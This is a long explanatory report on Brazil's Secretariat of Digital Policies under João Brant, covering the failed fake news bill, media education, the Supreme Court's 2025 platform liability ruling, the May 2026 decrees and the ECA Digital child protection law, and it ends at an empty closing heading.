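# Brazil's Secretariat of Digital Policies under João Brant and the regulation of platforms and AI

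## The secretariat's mandate and the ideas João Brant brought to it (2022–2023)

The Secretariat of Digital Policies (Secretaria de Políticas Digitais) is a unit of the communications office of the Brazilian presidency. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created it on 1 January 2023, the first day of his third term, and João Brant, a political scientist with a long career in media policy, became its head. The secretariat helps form the government's positions on social media platforms, disinformation and artificial intelligence, and argues for them in public and before Congress, but it is not a regulator. Brant still held the post in September 2026, when Bitencourt interviewed him about the government's record (*Soberania digital vai muito além da agenda regulatória*, 2026).

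A minister heads the communications office, SECOM (Secretaria de Comunicação Social), and Paulo Pimenta was the first in Lula's third term. Most of SECOM's work is government publicity. It deals with the press, coordinates federal advertising and sponsorship, prepares material for the president's speeches and can require radio and television stations to carry official broadcasts. It also oversees EBC, the public company that runs TV Brasil and Rádio Nacional. According to Agência Brasil's *Minister Paulo Pimenta defines new operational flow for hiring at EBC* (2023), one of Pimenta's first acts was to require SECOM's prior approval for EBC's new contracts and tenders.

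### What the decree allows

The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 11.362, de 1º de janeiro de 2023* (2023) is the secretariat's legal basis. It set out SECOM's internal structure and took effect on 24 January 2023. Brant's secretariat was one of six at the same level, with those for the press and advertising among the others. The secretariat has two departments, one for promoting freedom of expression and one for online rights and media education.

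Article 23 lists the secretariat's powers. In the original wording it could:

- form and carry out policies to promote freedom of expression and access to information, and to counter disinformation and hate speech online, together with the Justice Ministry;
- propose policies on digital communication services;
- support measures to protect people whose rights others violate on those services;
- form policies for media pluralism and professional journalism and, with the Culture Ministry, for Brazilian content online;
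- form and carry out policies for the rights and well-being of children and adolescents online, with the Human Rights Ministry;
- form and carry out policies to teach people to use digital communication services, with the Education Ministry;
- deal with national and international bodies, with the Foreign Ministry, and coordinate with other ministries, universities, civil society and companies.

The secretariat may only "propose" under the second item, which comes closest to platform regulation, while under other items it may also "implement", usually alongside a ministry with its own staff and views on the subject. Articles 24 and 25 divide the work between the two departments. The freedom of expression department also promotes studies of the economic, social and cultural impact of digital services, and the online rights department supports policies on internet safety.

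These articles do not let the secretariat fine a company, license a service or order anyone to remove a post. A presidential decree could hardly have given it such powers, because new duties and penalties for private companies need a law from Congress. Lula issued the decree under a clause of the Constitution that lets the president organise the federal administration.

Lula amended the mandate in April 2025 through Decree 12.436. The decree added "information integrity", meaning the reliability, accuracy and consistency of the information people receive, to the aims in the first item, and gave the secretariat the new task of developing research policy on the same subject. It also named the Attorney General's Office (AGU), which represents the federal government in court and can sue on its behalf, as a partner on disinformation and hate speech. The secretariat itself still had no power to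 impose sanctions.

Articles 23 to 25 do not mention artificial intelligence, even after the amendment. Decree 12.627 added an article in September 2025 that does, but that article concerns digital transformation inside SECOM. The secretariat's work on the AI bill (PL 2338/2023, the proposed general law on artificial intelligence) therefore has to be based on its broader tasks, such as information integrity, digital communication services and coordination with other ministries.

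The secretariat is also small. The staffing table that the Presidência da República (2023) published with the original decree gave it 14 of SECOM's roughly 150 appointed posts. The September 2025 table gives it 19 of 199, including a new deputy secretary.

### Who does what in the federal government

Several other federal bodies have mandates that sound similar, and the closest is inside SECOM. Since March 2024 the Secretariat of Strategy and Networks has run the government's official social media accounts and planned responses to disinformation about the government's own policies and actions. The 2023 decree had given that second task to a predecessor, the Secretariat of Analysis, Strategy and Articulation. Brant's secretariat was therefore responsible for policy on disinformation in general, and never had the job of rebutting false stories about the government. The two units are separate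 on paper, but both answer to the same minister. Because that minister's office exists largely to promote the government, it is an awkward place from which to propose rules on what counts as reliable information.

The Justice Ministry (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública) has a National Secretariat of Digital Rights, which includes a directorate for promoting those rights. The ministry also oversees the Federal Police and the national consumer protection secretariat, which gives it access to investigators and sanctions that SECOM lacks. People move between these bodies. The head of that directorate, for example, has also worked in the SECOM minister's office and on disinformation for the presidency of the Supreme Court.

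The Management Ministry looks after the state's own digital services through its digital government secretariat, and its work on AI mainly concerns how public bodies use it. *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) cites the minister, Esther Dweck, as saying that more than 300 AI systems were in operation across 78 public bodies in November 2026 and another 600 were in development. A general governance policy was still unfinished.

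Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, is a regulator, unlike all of these. It enforces the 2018 general data protection law and can fine companies that break it. The AI bill would also have the ANPD coordinate AI oversight.

This division of labour may not last. In late November 2026, *Miriam Belchior ganha força para comandar supersecretaria digital de Lula* (Queiroz, 2026) described a digital agenda split among ministries and parties, and a plan for a "supersecretariat" under the president to run strategic digital investment in Lula's next term. *Lula avalia criar ministério com foco em governo digital* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that Lula was considering a full ministry that would also take over the state technology companies Serpro and Dataprev. Both plans were still under discussion.

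### Brant before the secretariat

Brant came to the job from activism and cultural policy. He studied radio and television at the University of São Paulo and earned a master's in media regulation at the London School of Economics. SET's *João Brant*, a short biography from Brazil's society of television engineers, lists him as a founder of Intervozes, an organisation that campaigns for communication rights. According to Secom's *Currículo*, he worked there from 2004 to 2012, the last five years as executive coordinator. He then advised São Paulo's city culture department and, in 2015 and 2016, served as executive secretary of the Culture Ministry, the second-highest post in a Brazilian ministry. In that period the government drafted a bill on video streaming, but Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff from office before it could reach public consultation. Brant later studied concentration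 in internet services as an associate researcher at the media observatory Observacom, finished a doctorate in political science at the University of São Paulo in 2018 and consulted for UNESCO several times.

From 2021 to 2022 he was general coordinator of Desinformante, an outlet that covers disinformation and platform policy, with interests close to those he took into government. After he left, Desinformante (2023) published an e-book on a duty of care for platforms, advertising on social networks, payment for journalism, a possible regulator, politicians' immunity, messaging apps and data access for researchers.

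### His argument in 2022

The fullest statement of Brant's thinking before he took office is a long interview in EPTIC, a Brazilian journal on the political economy of communication. Ramos and Martins (2022) interviewed him for *Caminhos para enfrentar os desafios nas comunicações, com vistas à democratização* while he was at Desinformante and Jair Bolsonaro was still president.

Brant argued that professional journalism organised public information from the end of the Second World War until about 2010. Public broadcasters and mass-market commercial media both wanted wide audiences, which pushed them towards common standards for handling news. He conceded that the system lacked pluralism and diversity, notoriously so in Brazil. But he thought it counteracted some ordinary human habits, such as spreading rumours, seeking confirmation of existing beliefs and avoiding people who think differently.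 He considered plainly unreliable information a fairly rare problem in those decades.

Then the platforms took over as organisers. Smartphones had become central to daily life, and people wanted the quick way the platforms offered to find relevant material on an internet too large to search by hand. The companies also discovered that exploiting traits of human psychology kept users online for longer and got them to click, post, tag and share. Each action produced data that gave the company a more detailed picture of the user, which it used to choose what the user saw next. Brant described this loop as economically virtuous for the companies and socially vicious for everyone else.

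In Brant's account, if the posts that win the most support from a user's own side also get the most visibility, anyone who wants a large audience has a reason to be inflammatory, which can easily lead to hate speech. Closed messaging groups add to the problem because outsiders cannot see or challenge what circulates in them. He saw disinformation as a consequence of how this system works. He compared the result to a digital state of nature, apologizing for using the concept loosely, because society had given up the social contract that used to govern its public information and had put nothing in its place.

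The historical part is the weakest. Brant offered no measurements of how reliable information was before and after 2010, and Helena Martins suggested a rival explanation to him, that parties, trade unions, the press and the state had all lost some of their ability to organise public debate. He agreed that this was part of the explanation, and that the years from 1950 to 2010 were neither stable nor uniform. If so, platforms are one cause among several, and changing their incentives would solve only part of the problem. Brant also did not treat platforms as purely harmful, recalling that social networks gave citizens new power at the start of the Arab Spring.

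His definition of disinformation follows from the same argument. He defined it as false or misleading information and news that people distribute to reach a wide audience, generally for political or economic ends, though he did not insist on the exact wording. English-language research often separates disinformation, which people spread knowing it to be false, from misinformation, which they spread in good faith. Brant found this distinction unhelpful for dealing with the problem, because a person who innocently forwards a false story is still part of the system that spreads it. His approach makes sense if the aim is to change how a platform distributes content, since the sender's intent makes no difference to the algorithm. It would be a poor basis for punishing individuals, because intent usually matters a great deal in deciding whether to punish someone.

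Brant said that if a system produces the same bad results every day whatever goes into it, "the problem is the system". He compared acting on one false post after another to wiping ice dry, a Brazilian expression for futile work, and concluded that a regulator should instead ask the company to show that it is changing the system.

### The European model and Brazil's capacity

He found a version of this idea in the two platform laws the European Union had just approved. Brant read the Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition, as a way to lower the barriers that keep rivals out and to catch practices that ordinary competition law tends to let through. His example was Facebook's and Google's acquisitions, which he saw as a sustained effort to stop competitors from growing. He called the law restrained, but liked that its aims went beyond economics to the protection of democratic debate.

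The Digital Services Act deals with how platforms handle content, and it mattered more to his later work. He said it starts from freedom of expression, privacy, human dignity, and the rights of children and consumers, along with ways to reconcile these rights when they conflict. He noted that the EU had first wanted to be tougher on disinformation but drew back after both civil society and companies objected. The Act still requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create, meaning harm that comes from how the whole system works rather than from a single post, and to take steps to reduce them. Brant thought this promising, but he said the duty could turn out strong or weak depending on the regulator, and nobody could yet be sure of good results.

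He also had a practical reason for following Europe. Brazil's data protection law had "hitched a ride" on the European one, because companies were already changing their products for Europe and could make the same changes in Brazil at less cost. Brazil might benefit in this way again. This mattered to him because he had watched Facebook fight the Australian government over payments to news publishers and knew that even rich countries struggled to impose their rules.

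Brant was fairly pessimistic about Brazil. He thought good regulation required a state willing to face the problem soberly and boldly, and people with the skills to design the rules. In his view, Latin America lacked that political will and had too few people with those skills. He cited the fake news bill (PL 2630/2020), arguing that two years of debate had not produced sufficiently robust proposals. He thought politicians wanted quick and simple answers, and he admitted that his own field had failed to recognise how urgent the problem was.

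Brant also considered who would enforce such a law. He preferred one broad framework for all electronic media, built on principles already in the Constitution. Failing that, Brazil could regulate piece by piece, with one law for video streaming and a new structure for platforms. A third possibility was to expand Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. Anatel had the advantage of already existing, but he expected civil society to object for fear that a telecoms approach would make the rules for the internet more rigid. Whatever the choice, he wanted some part of government to have an overall view of digital policy across the ministries. The secretariat he went on to lead can coordinate with those ministries but has no authority over them.

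### Article 19 and the path of a bill

The law in force when Brant took office, by contrast, dealt with individual posts. Under the original rule in Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, if someone posted a defamatory claim about a shopkeeper and the platform left it up after she complained, she could not yet claim damages from the platform. She first had to obtain a court order identifying the specific content, and the platform became liable only if it then failed to remove the post by the deadline. For intimate images published without consent, a notice from the person shown was enough, and copyright fell under separate rules. Platforms remained free to remove posts under their own terms of service.

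Supporters of the rule argue that a company facing liability after every complaint would delete a lot of lawful speech to be safe, and that judges are better placed than companies to decide what is illegal. Critics object that courts are slow and a post can do its damage within hours. From Brant's point of view, the rule also fell short because it did not require platforms to examine or change the system that had spread the post. The Supreme Court narrowed the platforms' protection in 2025, but a general duty like the European one would normally come through legislation.

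Such a law has to pass both houses of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies with 513 members and the Senate with 81. Bills from senators start in the Senate, and those from deputies or Brazil's president start in the Chamber. In each house, a bill normally goes through one or more committees, where a legislator appointed as rapporteur writes a report and often a complete replacement text. Members can vote to treat a bill as urgent, which lets it go to the floor before the committees have finished. The president of each house largely controls its agenda, so a bill can wait for years without a vote. To pass, an ordinary bill needs a majority of the votes cast, with more than half the members present.

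The second house can then approve the bill, which sends it to the president; reject it, in which case the bill fails; or amend it, which returns it to the first house for a final decision on the changes. The president has fifteen working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each house. The fake news bill and the AI bill both started in the Senate, so any changes the Chamber makes have to go back there. The secretariat has no vote at any stage, but it can suggest wording, try to persuade rapporteurs and party leaders, and advise the government on what to support or veto.

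## The failed fake news bill and the turn to information integrity (2023–2024)

The government first tried to obtain such a law through a bill already in Congress. The Senate had passed the fake news bill in 2020, but it then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, where Orlando Silva was rapporteur. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The attacks made the debate on the bill more pressing, as Coutinho and Kira wrote that April in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* (2023).

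On 30 March the government sent Silva its own draft. According to Rede Onda Digital's *PL das Fake News*, the draft kept the core of his text but added an autonomous body to enforce it. This body would write detailed rules, identify risks and set penalties. A levy on social networks and search engines with more than 10 million users would fund it. The law school IDP (2023) counted 59 articles in the executive's proposal, which it dated to April. The draft went out in the government's name, and it is unclear how much of it Brant's secretariat wrote.

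### What the bill would have required

*Parecer proferido em plenário ao Projeto de Lei nº 2.630, de 2020* (Silva, 2023), presented on 27 April, contains the version of the bill for the floor vote. This version covered social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than 10 million monthly users in Brazil. It exempted online shops, non-profit encyclopedias and several other kinds of service.

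The central duty was close to the European one that Brant had praised in 2022. Each company would have to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching any feature that could seriously affect them. The risks included illegal content, racism, violence against women, and harm to children, public health, elections and freedom of expression. The company would have to examine how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems contributed to these risks, and take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them, such as changing an algorithm.

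The bill also created a duty of care. Companies would have to work diligently to prevent and reduce seven kinds of illegal content: crimes against the democratic state, terrorism, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, crimes against children, racism, violence against women, and breaches of health measures during a public health emergency. Compliance would depend on a company's efforts as a whole, so one missed post would not count as a violation.

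The bill would have made two exceptions to Article 19 of the Marco Civil. The first covered paid content. If a fraudster paid a platform to promote a false investment offer, a victim could claim damages from the platform without first going to court to have the advertisement removed. The second covered emergencies. If a listed risk was imminent, or a company had responded negligently, an authority could open a "security protocol" for up to 30 days, covering named companies and subjects. A user's notice would then be enough to prove that the company knew about a post, and the company could be liable for the harm the post caused. The authority could extend the protocol if it reviewed the need every 30 days, and the bill set no maximum length.

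Much of the rest of the bill dealt with transparency. Companies would have to publish moderation reports twice a year, pay for an annual external audit, keep a public archive of advertisements and give academic researchers free access to data. They would also have to tell users why they had removed a post and answer requests for review.

Platforms would also have to pay for the journalism they used. An outlet would qualify if it had existed for at least two years, regularly produced original journalism, and had an address and a responsible editor in Brazil. Outlets could negotiate together, and a platform could not remove news to avoid paying. The bill left the method for calculating payments to later regulation.

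Penalties ranged from a warning to temporary suspension of the service. Fines could reach 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, up to a maximum of R$50 million (about US$10 million at the time) per violation. For the largest companies, this cap would have kept each fine below 10% of revenue.

### The missing supervisor

Silva's text did not specify who would open a security protocol or impose a fine. It no longer included the autonomous body proposed by the government, although an annex still mentioned an "independent regulator". The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, companies, civil society and academics, would write guidelines, approve codes of conduct and analyse the risk reports, but would have no power to punish anyone.

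Silva said in Congresso em Foco's *Orlando Silva fala sobre o PL das Fake News* that Anatel might take the job. The digital rights coalition CDR (2023) firmly opposed this, arguing that Anatel lacked the legal power and expertise to regulate internet services, had handled the 5G auction badly and gave civil society little say. CDR wanted a new autonomous body with a council drawn from several sectors. An expert who spoke to Brasil de Fato complained that the draft deputies were about to vote on promised an autonomous body without giving any hint of what it would look like. She also thought regulatory agencies were easy to capture.

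### The companies' campaign and the withdrawn vote

On 25 April the Chamber voted 238 to 192 to treat the bill as urgent, and scheduled the main vote for 2 May. Google then placed a message beside the search box on its home page, warning that the bill could increase confusion about what is true or false in Brazil. The message linked to an article by Marcelo Lacerda, the company's director of government relations. According to Cleber Toledo's *Secretaria Nacional do Consumidor exige que Google também divulgue argumentos a favor*, the Justice Ministry's consumer protection secretariat ordered Google to label such material as advertising and to also show arguments for the bill. Google removed the link soon after the announcement.

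A company is entitled to oppose a bill, but few opponents can make their case on a page that so many people use every day. The ministry's demand for a label was fairly easy to defend, but it was much harder to justify making a private company publish arguments for a bill that the government itself backed. That demand gave critics a good example of what they feared.

On 2 May Silva asked for more time and Arthur Lira, the Chamber's president, took the bill off the agenda. Its supporters were not confident of a majority. Many of them blamed an alliance between the technology companies and the far right, though the bill's lack of a supervisor had also made it harder to defend.

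The bill never returned to the floor. In April 2024, while Elon Musk was attacking the Supreme Court over orders to block accounts on X, Lira said that Silva's text had no future and announced a working group to start again. He set it up in June with 20 deputies and a 90-day deadline, but it did not produce a new bill.

Payment for journalism had moved to a separate bill, PL 2370/2019. In December 2023, Brant called for changes to the bill before a vote, according to Congresso em Foco's *Governo busca projeto equilibrado para remuneração ao jornalismo* (2023). The government considered the bill a priority but worried that it would create media monopolies. This was a real risk, since large publishers have more material to sell and more bargaining power than small ones.

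### Would the state police speech?

An opponent of the bill quoted in Congresso em Foco's *PSDB declara voto contra o PL das Fake News* (2023) was open to some regulation of platforms but argued that, with or without a new agency, control over speech would pass through the executive, whether under Lula or a later president. According to CPAD News, Deputy Deltan Dallagnol claimed that the duty to act preventively against potentially illegal content could lead to bans on some Bible verses.

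Silva's text already addressed part of this. It protected religious expression, including the full presentation of sacred books, and limited the duty of care to content that was already illegal. Companies would still decide what to do about individual posts. Brant later argued to Congress's advisory council on communication, in Senado Federal's *Reunião 04/05/2026* (2026), that balanced regulation protects press freedom, partly because the shift of advertising to digital services has left news organisations short of money. He admitted that people could spend a semester discussing what good regulation means.

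Dallagnol's claim was exaggerated, but these answers leave some problems. A company trying to avoid penalties might have removed a lawful sermon because it looked like illegal discrimination, and a general principle about sacred books would have given its moderators little practical help. The health category was riskier because it included "opposing" the execution of health measures in an emergency, so a cautious company could easily have removed legitimate criticism of government policy. The bill also treated politicians better than other users. It extended parliamentary immunity to their social media posts and required courts to restore official accounts within 24 hours if a platform had wrongly restricted them. Nobody could answer the central fear, that a president could influence enforcement, without knowing who the enforcer would be.

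A related objection to SECOM's role is that an office that promotes the government has an interest in how platforms and news organisations treat the government. The government could reply that its draft gave enforcement to a separate body and left the final decision to Congress. Brant told the council that a government can help or hinder the press and should help more than it hinders. He also pointed out that Brazil had climbed 58 places since 2022, to 52nd, in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom ranking.

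Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders welcomed the government's efforts at the same meeting, but said that although Brazil's score had improved, part of its rise in the ranking came from worse conditions in other countries. Even a good record would not settle the objection, which is about what a less friendly government could do with the same powers. A separate enforcer would help with that but would not remove SECOM's conflict of interest when the rules are being written.

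### Cost and liability

The companies had been making their case since the Chamber's hearings in 2021, which Silva summarised in his report. Facebook's Rebeca Garcia warned against a very restrictive law. YouTube's Alana Rizzo told deputies that the platform removed 10 million videos every quarter. At that volume, being liable for individual posts could be expensive. Other participants thought the bill put too much responsibility on platforms, or feared that detailed rules would be hard for smaller firms to follow and would make the largest ones even more dominant.

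The bill partly addressed these concerns. Smaller services were exempt, fines had a cap, and companies would have a year to prepare for the risk assessments and audits. Brant's earlier argument that companies could reuse changes they were already making for Europe also applied to much of the bill. In his interview with Congresso em Foco, Silva accused the companies of making unreasonable criticisms because they profit from disinformation and incitement to violence.

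That accusation may be fair, but whether the rules were workable is a separate question. The European comparison is weakest for paid content, because the Digital Services Act does not make platforms automatically liable for harm from every advertisement they carry. Silva's text did not require a victim to show that the platform knew about the problem, and it had no explicit defence for a company that had checked the advertisement carefully. There is still a good argument for stricter rules on advertisements, since platforms are paid to spread them and can inspect them beforehand. But Silva's rules would have added a new cost and probably led platforms to reject some legitimate advertisers.

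### Media education and screen use

The secretariat did not need a new law for its work on media education, which teaches people to judge, produce and share information critically. In 2023 it held a public consultation that drew more than 400 contributions, and then launched the government's *Estratégia Brasileira de Educação Midiática* during the first Brazilian Media Education Week. Slides by Secom list more than 400 activities in 24 states for the week, with an estimated 54,000 participants. *Infâncias e Juventudes*, an academic collection, gives the same estimate of participants but lists 21 states.

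SECOM updated the strategy in 2025. According to the second edition, it was by then offering 81 free online courses with the Education Ministry, and teachers and other educators had earned more than 340,000 certificates since January 2023. In May 2026, Brant put the total above 400,000. The strategy aims to train 300,000 educators by 2027, but SECOM may not have met that target yet, because one person can earn several certificates. More than 80,000 activities had also been registered for the annual weeks, compared with about 400 for the first, but the increase is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an activity.

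Other programmes were smaller:

- a 225-hour course on media education and human rights, with more than 7,500 places;
- a course on girls' online safety, which more than 7,000 people had completed;
- student groups on information integrity at ten universities and federal institutes.

The chapter on results gives no total cost and does not measure whether teachers or pupils became better at recognising false information. *Educação midiática como política pública* (2025), by Martinelli, Parente and Filizola, examines how SECOM developed the policy, but Filizola works at SECOM, so the article is not an independent evaluation.

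Changes to the school system may last longer than the courses. The Education Ministry has added media education to its textbook requirements at nearly every level, and the National Education Council told schools to include it in their curricula from 2026. Brant told Congress's council that local school systems now need to act on this to receive their full share of Fundeb, the national fund for basic education. The secretariat helped bring about these changes, but the education authorities made the decisions.

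Its guide to children's screen use, *Crianças, adolescentes e telas*, also came out in 2025. It advises families and schools on screen time, well-being, data protection and online safety. It recommends no screens before the age of two, except for video calls, and no personal smartphone before twelve. The guide is not binding, and the strategy's second edition does not report its cost or any effect on children's screen time. A separate law from January 2025 restricts phone use in schools.

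### Information integrity abroad

The secretariat also promoted information integrity internationally. The second edition shares its definition with the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, under which information must be verifiable, diverse and accessible as well as reliable. Brant described information integrity to the council as a positive way to deal with disinformation and hate speech, with professional journalism as one of its main supports.

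This made the subject easier to agree on, because a government can fund journalism, research or teaching without ordering anyone to delete a post. But someone still has to decide which information is reliable enough to support. The idea also does little about the commercial incentives that Brant blamed in 2022, unless a government combines it with rules for platforms.

Brazil used its 2024 G20 presidency to promote information integrity. The group's digital economy ministers included it in their non-binding declaration in Maceió that September. Brazil, the UN and UNESCO launched the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change at the leaders' summit in Rio de Janeiro on 19 November. The initiative grew out of G20 discussions, but the Brazilian government (2024) described it as a separate partnership among states and international organisations.

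Countries that joined would contribute to a fund run by UNESCO, which would give grants to non-governmental organisations for research, communication strategies and public campaigns. The goal was to raise an initial US$10–15 million over 36 months, according to Global Issues' *New UN initiative aims to counter climate disinformation* (2024). Chile, Denmark, France, Morocco, Sweden and the United Kingdom had confirmed their participation by the launch.

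Brazil provided the fund's first US$1 million, but eligible proposals needed nearly US$38 million, Green Stories reported. Brant said in the same article that the fund was "already delivering results", but its first projects were only then ready to start. The Ford Foundation separately gave UNESCO's Brazilian office US$200,000 in August 2025 to support Brazil's role as co-president of the initiative, according to the foundation's grant record, *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organizations*.

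SECOM and the Foreign Ministry worked with UNESCO to launch a network of partners in Brasília on 26 March 2025, as Mustafa described on the official site of COP30, that year's UN climate conference in Belém. The network grew to more than a hundred civil society and academic organisations. SECOM also worked with the French government to train teachers in northern Brazil and help students report on the conference. The published results describe participation and activities but do not measure whether the work reduced climate disinformation or changed what people believed.

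## The Supreme Court ruling, the child protection law and pressure from the United States (2025–2026)

With the fake news bill stalled in Congress, the biggest change to platform liability came from the Supreme Court. The law firm Covington (2025) wrote that the government had changed its strategy and "nudged" the court to act. According to its *Relatório de Gestão 2024*, the Justice Ministry's digital rights secretariat (Secretaria Nacional de Direitos Digitais) prepared technical material in August 2024 so that the Attorney General's Office could take part in the case as an amicus curiae, an outside party that offers the judges its arguments. The ministry wanted platforms to remove plainly illegal content, such as child abuse images, without waiting for a court order.

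The court ruled by 8 votes to 3 on 26 June 2025 that Article 19 of the Marco Civil was partly unconstitutional, according to STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. The article generally made platforms liable only if they ignored a court order to remove content. In one of the two cases behind the ruling, a platform had deleted an online community only after such an order, and argued that it therefore owed no compensation. The judges found that the article gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy, and wrote new rules that apply until Congress passes a law.

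The judges revised those rules after requests for clarification. *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* (Coutinho, 2026) reported on 17 June 2026 that a unanimous vote had made the decision final immediately.

### What now makes a platform liable

Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada*, by one of the two justices in charge of the cases, contains the final wording. It sorts content roughly as follows:

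| Content or service | When the platform can be liable |
|---|---|
| Most illegal content, and accounts that users report as fake | After a notice, unless a careful review leaves reasonable doubt that the content is illegal |
| Illegal content in paid advertisements and boosted posts, or spread artificially, for example by bots | Without a notice, unless the platform proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
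| Seven kinds of serious crime | Without a notice, if the platform's systems for preventing or removing such content are inadequate |
| Defamation and other offences against a person's honour | After the platform ignores a court order |
| Private emails and messages, closed video or voice meetings, and services that do not interfere with what circulates | After the platform ignores a court order |

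Suppose a fraudster pays a platform to promote a fake investment fund, and a woman who sees the advertisement loses her savings. She can sue the platform even if nobody had reported the advertisement. The judge will presume that the platform was at fault unless it proves that it acted diligently to take the advertisement down. If the fraudster had posted the same offer without paying, the platform would normally be liable only if it left the post up after receiving a notice.

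If someone posts that a shopkeeper steals from her customers, the old rule still applies, and the platform owes her damages only if it ignores a court order. This makes some sense, because a moderator can rarely find out whether such an accusation is true. Once a court has found the accusation offensive, however, a notice is enough to require every social network to remove identical copies. It is not clear from the wording which rule applies if someone pays to promote the defamatory post.

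The court's rule on advertisements is milder than the one in the 2023 fake news bill, which had no explicit defence for a platform that had acted carefully. The court also ruled out strict liability (liability without fault) for everything its decision covers. Online marketplaces fall under the consumer protection code instead.

The court's list of seven serious crimes, which includes attacks on democracy, terrorism, and crimes against women and children, is close to the one in the bill. The judges added human trafficking and left out the bill's category on health emergencies.

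For these crimes, a platform is liable under the duty of care only if the victim shows a "systemic failure", meaning that the platform did not take adequate measures to prevent or remove this kind of content. A single missed post is not enough, though the ordinary notice rule still applies to that post. Measures are adequate if they provide the highest level of safety that current technology allows for that type of service. Platforms had 60 days from the publication of the June 2026 minutes to put them in place.

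This part of the ruling is closest to what Brant argued for in 2022, because liability depends on whether the platform's moderation system is adequate. But a judge normally sees a single claim after the harm has happened, and an individual victim will find it hard to prove that a whole system is inadequate. A regulator that could demand data from the company would be better placed to prove it.

The ruling also adds to the worry that companies will remove too much. Users can ask a court to restore posts removed under the duty of care, but platforms will not owe them compensation even if the court agrees. The exception for reasonable doubt should help with ordinary notices, although Justice Flávio Dino, Lula's former justice minister, voted against including it. ARTIGO 19 (2025), a freedom of expression organisation, pointed out that liability after a notice used to be an exception and now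 applies to nearly all crimes and unlawful acts.

Platforms must also run a notice system with fair procedures, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil.

### The decrees of May 2026

The court asked Congress to pass a new law, and the Justice Ministry had already drafted one on digital services. Casa Civil, the ministry that coordinates the government, ran meetings on the draft from January to June 2025. SECOM, the Finance and Communications ministries and several other bodies took part. The government announced the bill but had not sent it to Congress as of October 2025, Covington noted.

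Lula then issued two decrees. The first, Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), amends the 2016 regulation of the Marco Civil. According to the law firm BMA, it covers the duty of care, notice and removal procedures, advertising, transparency, legal representation and the storage of certain connection data. The second, Decree 12.976, addresses online violence against women. It shortens the deadlines for removing content and restricts the use of AI to produce intimate images. Both decrees took effect on 20 July, according to TozziniFreire's *Brasil* (2026).

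The decrees also gave Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, the power to regulate platforms on these matters and check that they comply. The fake news bill had failed partly because nobody knew who would enforce it, and three years later the government gave much of that job to an existing regulator without a vote in Congress.

Critics questioned whether a decree could do this. Samara Castro, chief of staff to SECOM's minister, replied at a conference in June that the decrees create no new obligations and only bring the existing regulation into line with the court's reading of the law (Coutinho, *STF deve dar sinalização final sobre Marco Civil*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Brazil new rules for internet application providers* (2026), by contrast, describes the first decree as introducing new obligations and expanding the duty of care.

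Castro's claim is hard to accept in full, because shorter deadlines and a new supervisor change what companies have to do. But the government's legal position improved a week later, when the court's final text recognised the president's power to regulate the subject and organise federal supervision of platforms. The text does not settle whether each article of the decrees stays within the ruling. The Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) accepted in its *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* that the ruling had left a legal gap and that platforms and users needed more certainty.

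### The child protection law

The Justice Ministry's digital rights secretariat made child protection its first priority in 2024, partly because it expected more agreement on it than on other subjects. In August 2025 the influencer Felca published videos about the "adultization" of Brazilian children online, meaning content that presents them in adult or sexual ways. The videos caused a public outcry, and within weeks Congress passed a bill that had been before it since 2022. Lula signed it on 17 September as Law 15.211, known as ECA Digital after the existing child protection statute, and it took effect on 17 March 2026.

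The law covers digital products and services aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, so it applies to general social networks and games as well as children's apps. Providers must check users' ages, offer parental supervision tools and follow special rules on advertising and on reporting abuse. Social networks must link the accounts of users aged up to 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. Covington also noted a clause against censorship and a ban on mass surveillance.

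Lula signed the implementing decree one day after the law took effect. Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) requires providers to prevent excessive or compulsive use by children. It names four features that encourage such use:

- hiding natural stopping points;
- starting new content without a request;
- rewarding users for the time they spend;
- sending too many notifications.

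A video app that plays one clip after another for a 13-year-old without a pause, and gives a bonus for staying, would have at least three of these features. The decree also targets manipulative design, such as making an account needlessly hard to cancel or inventing a deadline to hurry a child into a purchase.

The decree also covers chatbots. If children are likely to use one, its provider must make clear that they are talking to an automated system, prevent it from manipulating their behaviour, assess the risks its algorithm poses to their health and safety, and put safeguards in place. The ANPD will write the detailed rules.

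The strictest age checks apply to things that children may not legally have or see, such as alcohol, weapons, gambling and pornography. These include loot boxes, which are boxes of random prizes that video game players buy or earn. Providers must verify age with a highly reliable method and block minors. Gambling and pornography services must also find and close accounts that minors already hold.

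Such checks also affect adults, because a site cannot tell which visitors are children without checking everyone. To limit the loss of privacy, the decree provides for an "age signal", a credential that confirms a person's age or age group and reveals nothing else. How well this protects privacy will depend on the technical standards the ANPD sets.

The ANPD enforces the law. In September 2025 Lula turned it from an authority into a full agency through a provisional measure, which Congress then had to consider. Fines can reach 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation, the same ceiling as in the fake news bill. A company can also face suspension or a ban. IX Fórum's *Mecanismos de controle para a Internet no Legislativo* describes how suspensions and bans would work, through blocking orders to internet providers, traffic exchange points and the services that translate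 web addresses.

The ANPD now has to supervise platforms and protect children online as well as enforce data protection law, and the AI bill would add more work. Giving all this to one regulator avoids gaps between agencies, but it could leave the ANPD with more duties than its staff can carry out.

### What the secretariat contributed

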